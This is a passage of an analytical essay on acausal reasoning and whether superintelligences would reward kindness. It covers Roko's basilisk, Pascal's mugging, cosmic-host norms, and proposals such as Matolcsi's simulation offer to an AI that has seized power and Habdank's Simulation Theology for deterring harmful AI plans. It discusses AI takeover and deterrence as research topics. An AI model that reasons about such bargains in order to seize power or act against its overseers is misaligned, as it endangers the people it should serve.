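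A superintelligence and the humans it cannot meet can be connected only through reasoning. If it is rational for a superintelligence to reward kindness, people who think carefully may be slightly more likely to conclude that it does. Nobody knows whether the effect is as large as one percentage point, or whether there is any effect at all.

### Cooperation between agents who reason alike

Oesterheld's superrational cooperation relies on similar reasoning, so neither party has to simulate the other.

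He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little left. She can gain 1 unit by reducing it further, or she can start a society full of art and science, which gives 100 units to agents elsewhere who value those things. In another universe, an agent who cares about art lives in a world with plenty of art and much suffering. Each gets 1 unit if both help themselves, and 100 if both help the other. Cooperating is worthwhile by evidential reasoning if it raises the probability that the other agent cooperates by more than one percentage point.

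The correlation with any one agent can be much weaker if there are many of them. Suppose that 99.99% of agents are not correlated with you but a billion are, and that if you cooperate, each of those billion is one percentage point more likely to cooperate. You should then expect 10 million more cooperators if you cooperate. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, which discusses the same idea under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds", argues that small chances average out over so many agents to a fairly dependable total, so this is not a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. The comment also warns that agents who think alike tend to share biases, so they may all go wrong together.

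The theory's main attraction for anyone hoping for a reward is that it doesn't require reciprocity. Oesterheld argues that an agent should help cooperators who can't help it in return, because its decision may be correlated with those of other agents who can help it. A superintelligence with nothing to gain from humans might therefore help them, and take its own helpfulness as evidence that more powerful beings will help it.

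But this reasoning favours beings who cooperate for the same sort of reason, and probably few humans do. Oesterheld himself says that acting for a certain reason gives you no evidence about agents who don't care about that reason, so it would be futile to cooperate superrationally with 19 people who make fun of superrationality. Most kind people have never heard of the idea. They are kind out of sympathy or habit, so their kindness is hardly evidence of what a superintelligence will conclude from decision theory.

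Oesterheld doubts that our decisions are correlated only with those of near-copies of ourselves. He points out that minds with very different values can use the same decision theory, so a human and an alien might reason alike about cooperation and about little else. He also admits that there is no agreed method for working out how strongly two agents' decisions are correlated. Even on his more hopeful view, the theory seems to cover only the few humans who are kind *because* they accept an argument of this sort.

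The correlation between your choice and other people's can also disappear once you know what they will do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, you are about to post your answer in the letter game when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so you may as well defect. Similarly, a superintelligence that has modelled humans in detail already knows how we behave, so deciding to reward us would give it no further evidence that we behave well. The better it can predict us, the less reason it has to cooperate with us on these grounds, unless it can somehow set aside what it knows.

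### Paying for a branch that never happened

Some agents would set such knowledge aside. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Alexander used to argue that strong superintelligences might treat weak ones fairly. In it, a predictor asks you for $5 after you lose a coin toss. If you had won, it would have given you $1,000,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing.

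Committing to pay would have been worthwhile before the toss, but paying now just loses you $5. Under causal decision theory, you should refuse. The same is true under the usual form of evidential decision theory, because the coin has already landed and your paying can no longer be evidence that it landed in your favor.

An agent pays if it follows an *updateless* decision theory, which means doing whatever it would have committed itself to before it learned the facts. It still responds to information. If it bites into an apple that tastes foul, it throws the apple away, because it would have adopted that policy beforehand. It differs from other agents only in unusual cases like this one, where somebody has rewarded or penalised it according to what it would do in a situation that might never arise.

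Oesterheld's main argument for updatelessness is that an agent that expects such cases, and can change how it thinks, would make itself updateless in advance. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, one reader rejects the conclusion because he cares only about what happens in the real world. Once he knows he has lost the toss, he sees no reason to act for the sake of a world where he won it. Another replies that something must be wrong with this view, since the first reader's earlier self would want to overrule a later self who knows more. The first reader answers that the two selves have different incentives, so there is no puzzle.

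The dispute is less stark if Everett's many-worlds view is true and the coin toss is a quantum event, because both results then happen. The person who pays $5 enables someone with the same past, in another branch, to receive $1,000,000. She still gains nothing herself, but people make similar sacrifices for relatives.

An updateless superintelligence would avoid the problem that the postal worker illustrates, because it would follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew anything about human behaviour. But a policy of rewarding kind humans would have been worth choosing only if human behaviour depended on it. The superintelligence would still have no reason to reward people who would have behaved the same way regardless.

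### Roko's basilisk

The same reasoning can produce a threat, as in Roko's basilisk. Roko imagined an otherwise benevolent superintelligence that punishes people who knowingly failed to help create it, perhaps by torturing simulations of them. People who foresee this will supposedly work harder to build it, and the sooner it exists, the more lives it can save. The threat can influence only people who have heard of it, so reading the argument seems to put the reader in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted Roko's post from the site and banned discussion of it for several years.

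The obvious objection is that the punishment would come too late, because everyone who was going to help create the superintelligence would have done so before it existed. Torturing a simulation of someone who did nothing would use computing power without making the superintelligence arrive any sooner. A superintelligence that used causal decision theory would therefore not do it.

An updateless one might, if the policy of punishing had been worth having. Suppose that the help of one person is worth 100 units to it and that punishing one person costs 1 unit. Suppose also that, among people who know the argument, the policy raises the share who help from 1% to 3%. For each person who knows the argument, the superintelligence then gains

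0.02 × 100 − 0.97 × 1 = 1.03 units.

If nobody responds to the threat, the share stays at 1%, and the policy yields

0 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.99 units.

A superintelligence only loses by threatening people who ignore threats, so it has no reason to threaten them if it can predict their response. Someone who has decided to ignore such threats is therefore safer than someone who tries to comply and falls short. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the same view of threats that humans might make against an AI, saying in his comments on Matolcsi's post that sane reasoners ignore them.

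Some ordinary people couldn't ignore a threat of torture, and a superintelligence might predict that they would give in. But pride or anger often leads people to resist blackmail, even when giving in would leave them better off. One commenter on the post cites natural human responses to threats as evidence that causal decision theory isn't very common among humans.

The basilisk also fails for the reason that made the promise of reward doubtful. Nobody alive today can tell whether a future superintelligence will carry out the threat. If people would be equally frightened either way, the superintelligence gains nothing by punishing anyone.

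A superintelligence has no incentive to reward or punish someone who refuses to respond to offers or threats. If she ignores a threat, she is no worse off than if the superintelligence had never considered her, but if she ignores a real offer, she loses what she could have had. In his own proposal, Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed, and he would let even an uncooperative one keep running on a server, partly so that nobody can call his offer a threat.

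### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's proposal reverses the roles. Humans in worlds where things go well provide the reward, and an AI that has seized power responds. If s is the AI's credence that it is in one of the simulations, his offer of ten planets for one is worth accepting when the expected gain, 10 × s, exceeds the expected loss, 1 − s, so the threshold for s is 1/11.

The AI might doubt that the simulators will hand over the prize. One commenter suggests that the AI would put the chance at 0.5, in which case the expected prize is five planets and s must exceed 1/6.

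Sparing humans could also lose the AI more than one planet. If it would otherwise turn the whole Earth into a factory for launching probes, leaving people alive might delay its expansion through space. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable every year. Allowing for rival aliens who are also expanding, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million. He thinks enough people would care about saving their families for the offer to reach one part in ten million. That is again ten times the AI's loss, so the threshold is still 1/11.

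Matolcsi would give up ten planets to save one because he gives weight to the ordinary wish that his friends and their children not be killed, as well as to total happiness. Someone who only wanted as much happiness as possible would refuse, because ten planets can hold more happy people. Matolcsi worries that he might feel differently a million years after surviving, so he wants to commit now. A commenter compares this to a child vowing to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult will ignore. Matolcsi answers that an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. His future self would be like the person in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed, who can no longer gain by paying.

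Another commenter points out that the AI can use the same strategy. After it wins, it could run its own simulations, in which young AIs that ignore human interests do well. Matolcsi replies that the prizes take more resources than the simulations. An AI that values every planet equally won't give up more than one planet to gain one, while some humans would give up far more than one to save the Earth.

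Soares objects that the number of simulations does no work. To see why, let w be the share of branches in which humans succeed, k the number of simulations that each successful civilisation runs, and n the number of planets it pays in each. An AI that wants as many planets as possible across all the branches should accept the offer if

w × k × n > 1 − w.

Only the product of k and n matters to this AI, so a million simulations with a prize of ten planets each are worth as much to it as one simulation with a prize of ten million planets. Matolcsi agrees, but he would still run the million simulations, because the first AI to seize power may not reason this consistently and may be swayed more by the thought that it is probably in a simulation.

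### Seventy-five coin tosses

By the same formula, if humans succeed in one branch out of a thousand, each successful civilisation must give up just over 999 planets to save one planet in each branch where humans fail. A civilisation that controls billions of galaxies would hardly notice the loss. But the number of planets it must give up rises as success becomes rarer, and this is the basis of Soares's main objection.

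Suppose that in our situation humans would succeed only if 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, all went the right way. The share of successful branches is then

(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³.

To get one star for each losing branch, a winning civilisation would have to give up about 3.8 × 10²² stars. Soares says the survivors would struggle to do this even if they gave up all their matter. He later said he picked 75 because it is roughly the point at which a whole universe is no longer enough to get one star, and that he never meant it as an estimate of our chances.

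His objection depends on the difference between a credence and a share of branches. You might have a credence of 1/10 that the billionth digit of π is 7, but the digit is the same in every branch. Similarly, you might think humans have a 20% chance of controlling superintelligent AI without thinking they control it in 20% of branches. If the outcome depends mainly on how hard the problem is, humans may succeed in nearly every branch or in almost none.

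Matolcsi replies that there is no reason to start counting from the present. The AI only has to believe that some civilisation roughly like ours succeeded and runs the simulations. That civilisation's history might have separated from ours 200 years ago. Soares accepts that starting earlier makes a large difference. Over fifty years, 75 chance events could change which people are born, and he thinks this would very likely be enough. But survivors from a branch that separated long ago have less reason to care about us in particular, and they have many more doomed populations to rescue.

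Some commenters suggest widening the scheme to include alien species, each of which would promise to help the others if it survived. Soares compares this to an insurance pool with high premiums. He also argues that the members' failures are correlated, since a problem too hard for humans may be too hard for most of the others.

Matolcsi also finds the figure unbelievable for a period of a few years in which wars, illnesses and political accidents could all affect how AI develops. A commenter supports him by arguing that whether Soares was ever conceived probably depended on a tiny quantum event. If Soares's work lowers the risk of disaster by even one in ten billion, then that one event changed the share of successful branches by about 10⁻¹⁰, which is almost four trillion times 2.6 × 10⁻²³. Matolcsi says that if the share really were that small, Soares would do more good by buying mosquito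 nets.

Soares can reasonably answer that he doesn't know whether our situation is hopeless, and that his work is worth doing because it may not be. The tiny share applies only if our situation is hopeless, and he would agree that his work makes almost no difference in that case. The commenter's argument therefore doesn't refute him, although it makes it harder to believe that success is so rare in every situation that looks like ours. Soares's best guess is that more than 75 events would have to change to save a doomed world starting from today, but he says he hasn't thought about it in detail.

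### What Soares conceded

Soares did give up a different argument, about whether survivors could work out which civilisations had died. He had argued that they could easily invent plausible civilisations, but that nearly all of these would never have existed, so the survivors would use most of their planets to reward AIs that weren't real. Each extra bit of uncertainty would halve the share that reached any real AI. He guessed that at least 50 bits would remain, enough to cut the share by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

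Matolcsi replied that the simulated AI doesn't have to match a real one. An AI that has just seized power can't tell whether its world began with the Big Bang or is a simulation based on a guess. Every AI in that position faces the same offer, and together they get more planets if they accept it. He and Soares then negotiated a bet, which required each of them to write out his claims precisely enough for judges to assess. Soares conceded the point before they agreed on terms.

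Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much, because a perfect reasoner might recognise that physics makes its world likely and that no simulator would happen to choose it. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool. But he had already noted that the survivors don't need to fool anyone, since they could find a real alien species whose AI was about to destroy it and openly trade with the AI for the species' survival.

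He didn't withdraw the objection about the 75 events. He also still thinks the proposal amounts to hoping that aliens will buy us from the AI that defeated us, and that many of the buyers might want us for purposes we would find strange or unpleasant. But he accepted that the share who would pay because of a bargain, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small.

They also disagreed about whether people alive today have any part in that bargain. Matolcsi holds that our decision to honour the bargain if we succeed is evidence that others will too, so our own decision would help save us. Soares compares this to a child who watches a fireman pull a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong; the child deserves almost no credit. On Oesterheld's view, even a small correlation could be a reason to make the promise, whatever credit we deserve. But if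 Soares is right that the correlation is negligible, nothing we do now makes it more likely that distant civilisations will secure mercy for us.

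## What behaviour would be rewarded, and by which superintelligence

An AI that seizes power on Earth could read Matolcsi's post to learn exactly what it would have to do under his offer. A person who hopes for a reward from a superintelligence in another universe has no such description, so they have to work out which superintelligence to please and how.

### Porter's three questions

Mitchell Porter raised this problem in a LessWrong discussion more than fourteen years after Roko's post. He imagines an AI on Earth called TOM, and a superintelligence elsewhere in the multiverse called EGBERT, which has made a trillion simulations of TOM for reasons of its own. TOM comes to suspect this. It reasons that the simulated TOMs outnumber the original by a trillion to one, and concludes that it is probably at EGBERT's mercy. Porter asks three questions, and says that as far as he knows nobody has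 ever answered them coherently:

1. How does TOM know that EGBERT exists?
2. How does TOM know what EGBERT wants?
3. Why should TOM obey EGBERT and not EGBERT-2, which has also made a trillion TOMs but wants something different?

A believer might answer the first question by saying that every possible being exists. Porter points out that EGBERT-2 would then exist too, along with countless others whose wishes conflict. TOM could escape this difficulty only with evidence for EGBERT in particular, which a general argument for many worlds doesn't provide.

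Porter accepts much of the reasoning behind such stories. He thinks that if simulated TOMs outnumber the original, TOM should take that into account. He also thinks Newcomb's problem makes sense, because a program could have good reason to believe that a predictor has a copy of it. But he objects to the step from "I may be simulated" to "I should do what this particular being wants".

Another participant suggested that TOM could pick up on hints, as we do with people who won't say plainly what they want, though he warned that stories about bargaining with demons rarely end well. Porter replied that the original TOM can't receive hints, because nothing EGBERT does can reach Earth, and neither can simulated TOMs that are exact duplicates of it. If TOM does receive a real hint, he said, it must be in a simulation, dealing with somebody who has ordinary causal power over it.

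Dr Evil's case is different because the philosophers on Earth can send a message to the Moon. Dr Evil and his duplicate both read it, so neither can tell from it which one he is. EGBERT can send messages only to its own simulations, and any TOM that receives one stops being a duplicate of the TOM on Earth.

Porter's dilemma is sound, but it applies only to messages. We can often guess what people want without hearing from them. I have never communicated with most people in Peru, but I am confident that they would rather not be robbed. Perhaps someone could similarly work out what most superintelligences want by reasoning about how they arise and get along with one another.

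### Many gods

Porter's third question resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that betting on God is rational even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible benefits of believing are so vast (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pascal's Wager about God*). The objection, which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces to Diderot, is that if the possibility of an infinite reward is a reason to worship Pascal's god, it is equally a reason to worship any other god who might offer one.

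A natural reply to the many-gods objection is to bet on the most likely god. If one god has a 2% chance of existing and another 1%, and both offer the same heaven to their own followers, following the first is better. The objection therefore works best when we can't say which god is more likely. In *The Many-Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, Duncan (2018) distinguishes an ambitious version of the objection from a modest one. He argues that the ambitious version fails but that the objection can be revived.

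Some defenders of Pascal's wager say we should consider only gods that people have traditionally worshipped. This restriction still leaves several religions with incompatible demands. It helps even less with distant superintelligences, since there is no long tradition of worshipping any of them.

A rival weakens the case for good behaviour only if it rewards the opposite conduct or punishes good conduct. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. A god who rewards everyone makes no difference to the choice, because people get the same reward whatever they do.

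### When an act is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that some superintelligence rewards you for an act, and q the chance that one punishes you for it. Suppose the reward and the punishment are equally large, with a stake of R, and that the act costs you c. If nothing happens to people who don't perform the act, your expected gain from it is

pR − qR − c.

The act is therefore worthwhile, by this calculation, only if

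p − q > c/R.

Suppose that c is one happy day and R is 10¹² happy days, or about 2.7 billion years. Then p must exceed q by more than 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. The table shows how the answer changes when p is one in a million and q is almost the same:

| Chance of reward, p | Chance of punishment, q | Expected gain in happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00000099999 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −1 |
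| 0.000001 | 0.00000100001 | −11 |

In the first and last rows, q differs from p by only a thousandth of one per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a vengeful superintelligence with that precision.

A larger reward makes this worse. If R is 10²⁴ days, the answer depends on a difference of 10⁻²⁴ between p and q. What the act requires a person to give up then hardly matters, so she should give up everything she has to perform it if she thinks p is very slightly larger than q, or to avoid it if she thinks q is very slightly larger. With a reward of only 100 days, p would have to exceed q by 0.01, a difference that ordinary evidence can sometimes establish.

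Being unable to tell p and q apart is no evidence that they are equal. It may be more honest to have an imprecise credence, a range instead of a single number, an option Hájek and Jackson consider in their chapter on Pascal's wager. If you know only that p − q lies between −10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹, then your expected gain lies between −1,001 and 999 days. Since that range includes both losses and gains, the calculation can't settle whether to act, and you may as well decide on ordinary grounds, such as whether the act helps anyone.

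### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) showed that finite rewards can cause more trouble than the infinite ones in Pascal's wager. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again.

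A short computer program can calculate a number as large as 3^^^^3, so a rule that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses penalises a threat very little for being that large. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability hardly reduces the number.

He thinks the many-gods objection works against Pascal's original wager, because all the expected rewards are infinite and arguably cancel out. With finite stakes, an AI that calculated every probability would find tiny differences between them, and those differences would determine everything it did.

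*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to bring back double its value the next day. Pascal refuses and puts the chance that the mugger would keep a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal refuses again because a larger promise can be less believable, and he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

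The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet. Baumann (2009) explains the trick by comparing it to a game in which you name a number and your opponent then names a larger one. The mugger can always win because he chooses the prize after Pascal has stated the probability.

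In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader asks why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, since paying might cause them instead and the two possibilities seem to cancel. Another replies that people who say they will do something are more likely than chance to do it. Others doubt that this applies to someone who claims not to be human and has an obvious motive to lie.

The woman who hopes to please a superintelligence in another universe is in a weaker position than Pascal. The mugger has told Pascal what he wants, which is some reason to think that p is larger than q. The superintelligence has made no promise, so she has to invent both the offer and the being that makes it.

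### Ways to refuse

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that a person can deal with Yudkowsky's version of the mugging by deciding in advance to ignore all blackmail. Bostrom's mugger makes no threat, so this policy doesn't help Pascal. Philosophers and others have proposed several remedies that apply more generally.

One response to Pascal's mugging is to limit how good an outcome can be. Suppose that for Pascal no reward is worth more than a million happy days. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, even the best reward is worth only 10⁻¹⁰ of a day in expectation, so he keeps his wallet. But someone who has already reached the limit has no reason to want anything more, for himself or anyone else. The limit also leaves open what a superintelligence wants. A promised reward of fifty more years of life, about 18,000 days, is below Pascal's limit, so an act that takes one day is still worthwhile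 if p exceeds q by more than about 1 in 18,000.

Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. We ignore many tiny risks in daily life, but this rule is hard to apply consistently because the size of a probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose you ignore anything less likely than 1 in a million, and you think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some superintelligence rewards kindness. If you divide that chance equally among a thousand kinds of superintelligence, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million. You would then ignore every one of them, although their combined probability is a hundred times your threshold.

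The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty on credence that grows with the number of people at stake. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so your credence that you are that person should start at around 1/N. The expected number of lives you can save then stays the same however many the mugger mentions. If he gives you evidence that is a million times as likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying, you should act as if about a million lives were at stake, whether he claims a trillion or 3^^^^3.

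This penalty applies most naturally to threats against other people. Someone who hopes to live happily for a trillion years affects only one life, her own. We could extend the penalty by counting days instead of people. If people in her position typically lived for a trillion years, she would be surprised to find herself in the first eighty years. But this extension requires her to be indifferent between all the days of her life, as Elga thinks Dr Evil should be indifferent between himself and his duplicate. She might reject that requirement.

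A severe enough penalty also prevents people from learning from evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. If you give this less than a one in a googolplex chance, you should apparently keep believing he is a fraud even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Yudkowsky admits that the penalty leads to odd results like this, but says he can't find anything better than combining it with a penalty for complexity.

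In 2007 he had also considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computing. That would defeat the mugger's argument, but would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which takes much less computing than real galaxies.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post treats it as obvious that refusing him is not irrational, but concedes that assigning a lower probability to enormous rewards would not remove the problem entirely.

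### Following the numbers anyway

Some philosophers would accept the mugger's reasoning. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that will almost certainly kill you, but has a one in a billion chance of giving you, your family and your friends a happy life of a trillion years. Your expected lifespan would be 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000 years, so a fanatic would drink it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that refusing such gambles has even less plausible consequences than taking them.

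To avoid fanaticism, you must turn down some trade-offs that look very attractive. Suppose you can exchange a certain happy day for a 99.9% chance of ten happy days. That seems a good deal, and so does every further exchange in which the prize becomes ten times as large and the chance falls by a thousandth of its current value. After 10,000 exchanges, the prize is 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ days and your chance of winning it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Further exchanges make the chance as small as you like, so you can avoid fanaticism only by refusing one of them at some point. Wilkinson also argues that people who avoid fanaticism must let remote events influence how they rank their options, including events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

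In *Summary*, Harris illustrates Wilkinson's view with a choice between two charities. You can give £1,500 for mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or to a project to simulate brains in a way that would let valuable life continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but donating to it has a very high expected value. We at least know what the money is for, and it is more likely to help the project than to hinder it. A fanatic who wants to please a distant superintelligence doesn't know whether her act makes a reward more or less likely. Wilkinson's arguments are a reason to take p − q seriously if it is tiny but positive, but they don't show that p − q is positive.

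### Whether simple demands count for more

Rival demands may not cancel out if some are more likely than others. A believer could first argue that simpler demands are more likely. "Reward people who are kind" takes fewer words than "reward people who hop on one leg on the third Tuesday of every month", so a rule that favours short descriptions gives it more weight.

This eliminates many of the strangest rivals, but it gives no reason to favour "reward kind people" over "punish kind people". "Reward people who build computers" is short too, and a superintelligence might care much more about computers than kindness. Judging demands only by their length leaves us with a handful of simple ones that conflict.

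If social animals build most superintelligences and usually try to give them their own values, more superintelligences may favour kindness than cruelty, because social animals need to get along. This is a reason to think that p is larger than q, but its strength depends on how often the builders succeed and how often they resemble us. A superintelligence that escaped its builders' control might want anything, and one that arose in some other way might not have had builders who cared about kindness.

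### Norms that support themselves

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a different reason for expecting agreement. In *Acausal normalcy* he argues that we should ask what civilisations that can't communicate would broadly agree on, so that many of them would approve of our conduct at once. He thinks moral philosophy has been doing something like this all along. He considers it a mistake to concentrate instead on bargains with one particular superintelligence, which might treat us badly.

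Critch expects these norms to include respect for boundaries, such as skin, the walls of a house, or a national border. He compares "You should get my consent before entering my home" with a rule about following each season's fashions, and suggests that people find the first more important because it protects a boundary. He also thinks aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth.

It may seem circular for a civilisation to adopt a norm because others adopt it, when they are adopting it for the same reason. Critch answers with a theorem called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose we can prove that the civilisations are disposed as follows:

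□(□x → x) → x.

In words, if they can prove that "if x is provable, then x is true", they follow the norm. It follows that they do follow it:

1. If x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. So if x is provable, "if □x, then x" is provable too.
3. By their disposition, they then follow the norm. We have therefore shown that if x is provable, x is true.
4. Since we have just proved "if □x, then x", it is provable.
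5. By their disposition again, they follow the norm.

The proof doesn't require civilisations to simulate each other, so it avoids the endless regress that Heinen's superintelligences face. But x can be any norm. If civilisations had the same disposition towards a norm of enslaving the weak, the same five steps would show that they enslave the weak. Payor's Lemma explains how a norm could support itself, but we need some other reason to expect the norm to be kind.

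One such reason, Critch suggests, is that most species that exist want to exist, so they would not agree to rules that forbid it. That is plausible for civilisations of roughly equal strength. But a commenter points out that a being that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in cooperating, and that the norms of powerful beings may count for more. Critch chooses not to argue at length for the importance of boundaries, and he doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms.

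Even if he is right, a norm does not by itself imply a reward. Most people agree that we should not enter one another's homes uninvited, but nobody is rewarded for staying out. A norm of consent might even count against Alexander's merged being, which copies people as they die without asking their permission.

### What a cosmic host might want

Bostrom suggests several ways the members of a cosmic host might come to share norms. Advanced societies might develop similar values because similar forces shape them, or because they redesign themselves with the help of AI advisers. Members that still disagreed might coordinate by modelling one another's choices. He also allows that AIs that escape their makers' control might nearly all go wrong in the same way, in which case the host might agree on values that have little to do with human kindness.

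Bostrom also admits that the host could be anything from a single unified being to a group whose members are in conflict, in which case pleasing one may mean offending another. He compares us to a guest who follows the house rules even when they seem odd, but a guest can ask what the rules are. He says that without communication, it may seem that we can learn the host's views on morality only by thinking about morality ourselves.

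When Bostrom does draw conclusions about what the host would want, they mostly concern AI. He thinks it may want us to build a superintelligence that respects its norms, and may dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that we never build one. If so, the host might care far more about the work of a few engineers than about whether most people are kind. This is uncomfortably close to what Roko's basilisk demands, although Bostrom proposes no punishment. He adds that the host may judge how we reach our decisions as well as what we decide, and that a hard maximising attitude might itself be wrong. A person who behaved well only after calculating p − q might therefore displease the host.

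*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post from 2026, finds five assumptions in Bostrom's argument, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilisations and superintelligences are rational in a sense that we would recognise.
2. Some of them can coordinate on a very large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens throughout the cosmos.
4. Some of those preferences give us a moral or self-interested reason to comply.
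5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

The post describes many advanced civilisations that would be unlikely to reward us for anything. Some might blend into their surroundings and stop expanding, or hide for fear of attack. Others might stop almost all computation for billions of years, until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Some might refuse to influence younger civilisations because they value diversity. The post also distinguishes a norm, which persists because many parties expect one another to comply, from domination, in which a stronger party imposes a rule. If one superintelligence is much stronger than the rest, its wishes may be all that matters, and we can't infer them from what equals would agree on.

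The post proposes a list of norms that cooperative civilisations might share: keeping accurate beliefs, giving some weight to everyone who can be harmed, preventing extreme suffering, cooperating, and avoiding irreversible mistakes. These overlap a good deal with ordinary morality. But the list is meant for civilisations that are already reflective and cooperative, so it doesn't show that most civilisations would accept these norms.

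The author also began testing whether AI systems agree with one another, by giving language models 30 moral dilemmas along with written principles that gave varying weight to the cosmic host. GPT-5.1's answers generally favoured reducing suffering, Claude Opus 4.5's strongly favoured human welfare, and Gemini 3 Pro's were the most easily changed by the principles. These early results are only weak evidence about superintelligences, since different companies trained the models in different ways. But all three models learned largely from human writing, and if even they disagree, we should be less confident that minds from different planets would converge.

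### Tests of kindness

Simulators might also create a world to see how its most powerful inhabitants treat the weak. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes that our descendants do this. They could, for instance, simulate a world ruled by a group of old women who have mastered magic, and edit the women's thoughts so that they never notice anything wrong with the mathematics that makes magic seem possible. If the women spare some resources for the weak, the simulators bring the women into the real world and give them great wealth. If the women are cruel, they become ordinary citizens with no reward. Actors replace anyone the women try to torture.

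The purpose is to give every powerful being, including a hostile AI, some reason to suspect it is taking such a test. The post suggests the AI might then devote 0.0000001% of its universe to being kind to humans, and advises readers to be kind to weaker people and animals too.

Matolcsi raises Porter's second question in the comments and applies it to his own proposal as well as this one. He asks how the AI would know that the simulators care about humans rather than octopuses. The simulators might be made of crystal and care only that nobody breaks rocks. He also asks why the AI should look after existing beings instead of creating new ones, and says there are "infinite options".

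The author replies that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents. Earth's descendants could reach about 10²² stars, which is enough room for humans, octopuses and insects. Beings that want humans to suffer are probably rare, because evolution tends to produce similar values in different places.

Matolcsi accepts that there is room for humans and mosquitoes, but not for everything that might count as an agent or might be brought into existence. He adds that if the simulators can tamper with logic itself, the AI can't assume that they evolved or that simpler wishes are more likely. He says he has no idea how to please beings in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

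His objection is strongest against simulators about whom we know nothing. He suggests that superintelligences first make agreements with partners they have good reason to understand, such as the winners in branches of history that split from ours after ChatGPT came out, and only then with stranger beings. He expects these later trades to be harder and perhaps not to work at all. A person wondering how to behave also has to consider how well she understands her simulators. If they are human descendants, she knows something about their likely values, and kindness is a sensible guess. The further they are from anything human, the less reason she has to think that p is larger than q.

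Even human simulators might have other purposes. One commenter on the post argues that a powerful civilisation that had already made its AI safe would have no reason to run kindness tests, and that humans running them would be little evidence that anyone else does. The tests are also designed for rulers, so simulators who want to know how a tyrant treats her subjects may not care whether the subjects are kind to each other.

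### Simulation Theology

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AI systems a worldview he calls Simulation Theology, which specifies the simulator's purpose. In it, our universe is a simulation whose creator uses human lives to train a mind for work in the real world, much as engineers train a robot in a virtual world before giving it a body. The creator watches everything. If humans die out or lose their freedom, the simulation becomes worthless and the creator may end it, along with every AI inside. An AI that believed this would have a reason to protect humans even when no human was watching.

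Habdank grants that believing in a simulation does not by itself make anyone behave well. He cites Hanson's argument that people who suspect they are simulated have reason to worry less about the future and other people, and to try harder to be amusing. Hanson's simulators may stop watching people who bore them, while Habdank's creator wants people to live freely and in many different ways. The conduct this suspicion supports therefore depends on what the simulation is for.

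This affects a calculation Habdank uses to show how the belief might deter an AI. He multiplies three numbers: the AI's credence in Simulation Theology, the chance that a harmful plan would make the creator intervene or end the simulation, and the value the AI places on the simulation continuing. The plan is irrational if the product is greater than the AI's gain from it. With a credence of 0.01, a chance of 0.1 and a value of 1,000,000, the product is 1,000, so a plan that gains the AI 500 is not worth the risk. But suppose the AI also gives a credence of 0.01 to a creator who ends dull simulations, and thinks its plan would make the world exciting enough to lower the chance of such a creator ending it by 0.1. The two effects cancel, leaving the AI with a gain of 500.

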